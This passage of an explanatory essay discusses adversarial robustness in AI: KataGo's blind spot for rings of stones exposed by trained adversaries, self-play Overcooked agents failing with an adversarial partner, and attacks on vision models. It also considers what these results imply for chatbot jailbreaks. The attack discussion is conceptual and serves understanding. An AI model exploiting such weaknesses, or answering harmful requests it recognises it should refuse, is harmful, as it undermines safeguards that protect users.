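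The problem also occurs in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied a version of Overcooked, in which two players share a small kitchen. An agent trained through self-play earned a reward of 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The method for training that partner is designed to avoid simple sabotage, so the low score suggests that the agent depended heavily on its partner's habits. These results show that Go isn't a special case among games, but they answer only part of the objection because none of these agents is broadly trained.

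Training on human data alone doesn't remove a blind spot either. A Go network trained on a million human games still misjudged rings, because people rarely create them. Broad training should help with cases that are common in the data, as it did with ImageNet-A, but much less with cases that people also rarely encounter.

Attacks still fool leading commercial vision models, which also miss some easy questions about unaltered pictures. This is direct evidence that broadly trained models show both kinds of failure, so there is no need to extrapolate from Go to vision.

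Extrapolating from Go to jailbreaks takes more care. Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there seems little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in the near term. Go is simpler, but an attacker can download KataGo and train against a copy that never changes, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can watch for attacks and update the model. A jailbreak also doesn't necessarily reveal a gap in ability, because the chatbot may understand the request and answer when it should refuse. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who commented on the work in the same article, was more cautious about what it means for human advantages over AI. He thought the main lesson was that people do not fully understand the systems they build.

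### Can both readings be true?

A system can be uneven without being exploitable, and the reverse is also possible. If a program misjudges a simple kind of position but always prevents it from arising, the program is uneven, but opponents can't exploit the weakness. A program that errs only where every person would also err is exploitable, but those errors don't make it uneven compared with people.

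KataGo's trouble with rings of stones involves both lasting unevenness and a robustness problem. The flaw was in its network before anyone attacked it, but it took a trained adversary to expose the error.

Players' trust in the program may have helped hide the weakness. 羊城晚报 reports, in its coverage of Shin's match, that when a program leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents are almost sure it has a reply ready. But KataGo also leaves a ring alone when it has no reply. A player who trusts its judgement will look elsewhere and never test the ring.

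How much the weakness matters depends on how people use the program. Opponents who know how to build a ring can turn a rare gap in ability into a common cause of defeat, but the gap may only ever come up rarely if people use the program just to analyse ordinary games.

If the same weakness can be both a gap in learning and a target for attack, the two explanations differ mainly in what they predict. If robustness is a separate problem, systems could become steadily more even in ordinary use while trained attackers keep beating them. Strong systems should also keep failing at things people find easy, even when nobody is trying to make them fail, if the unevenness is lasting.
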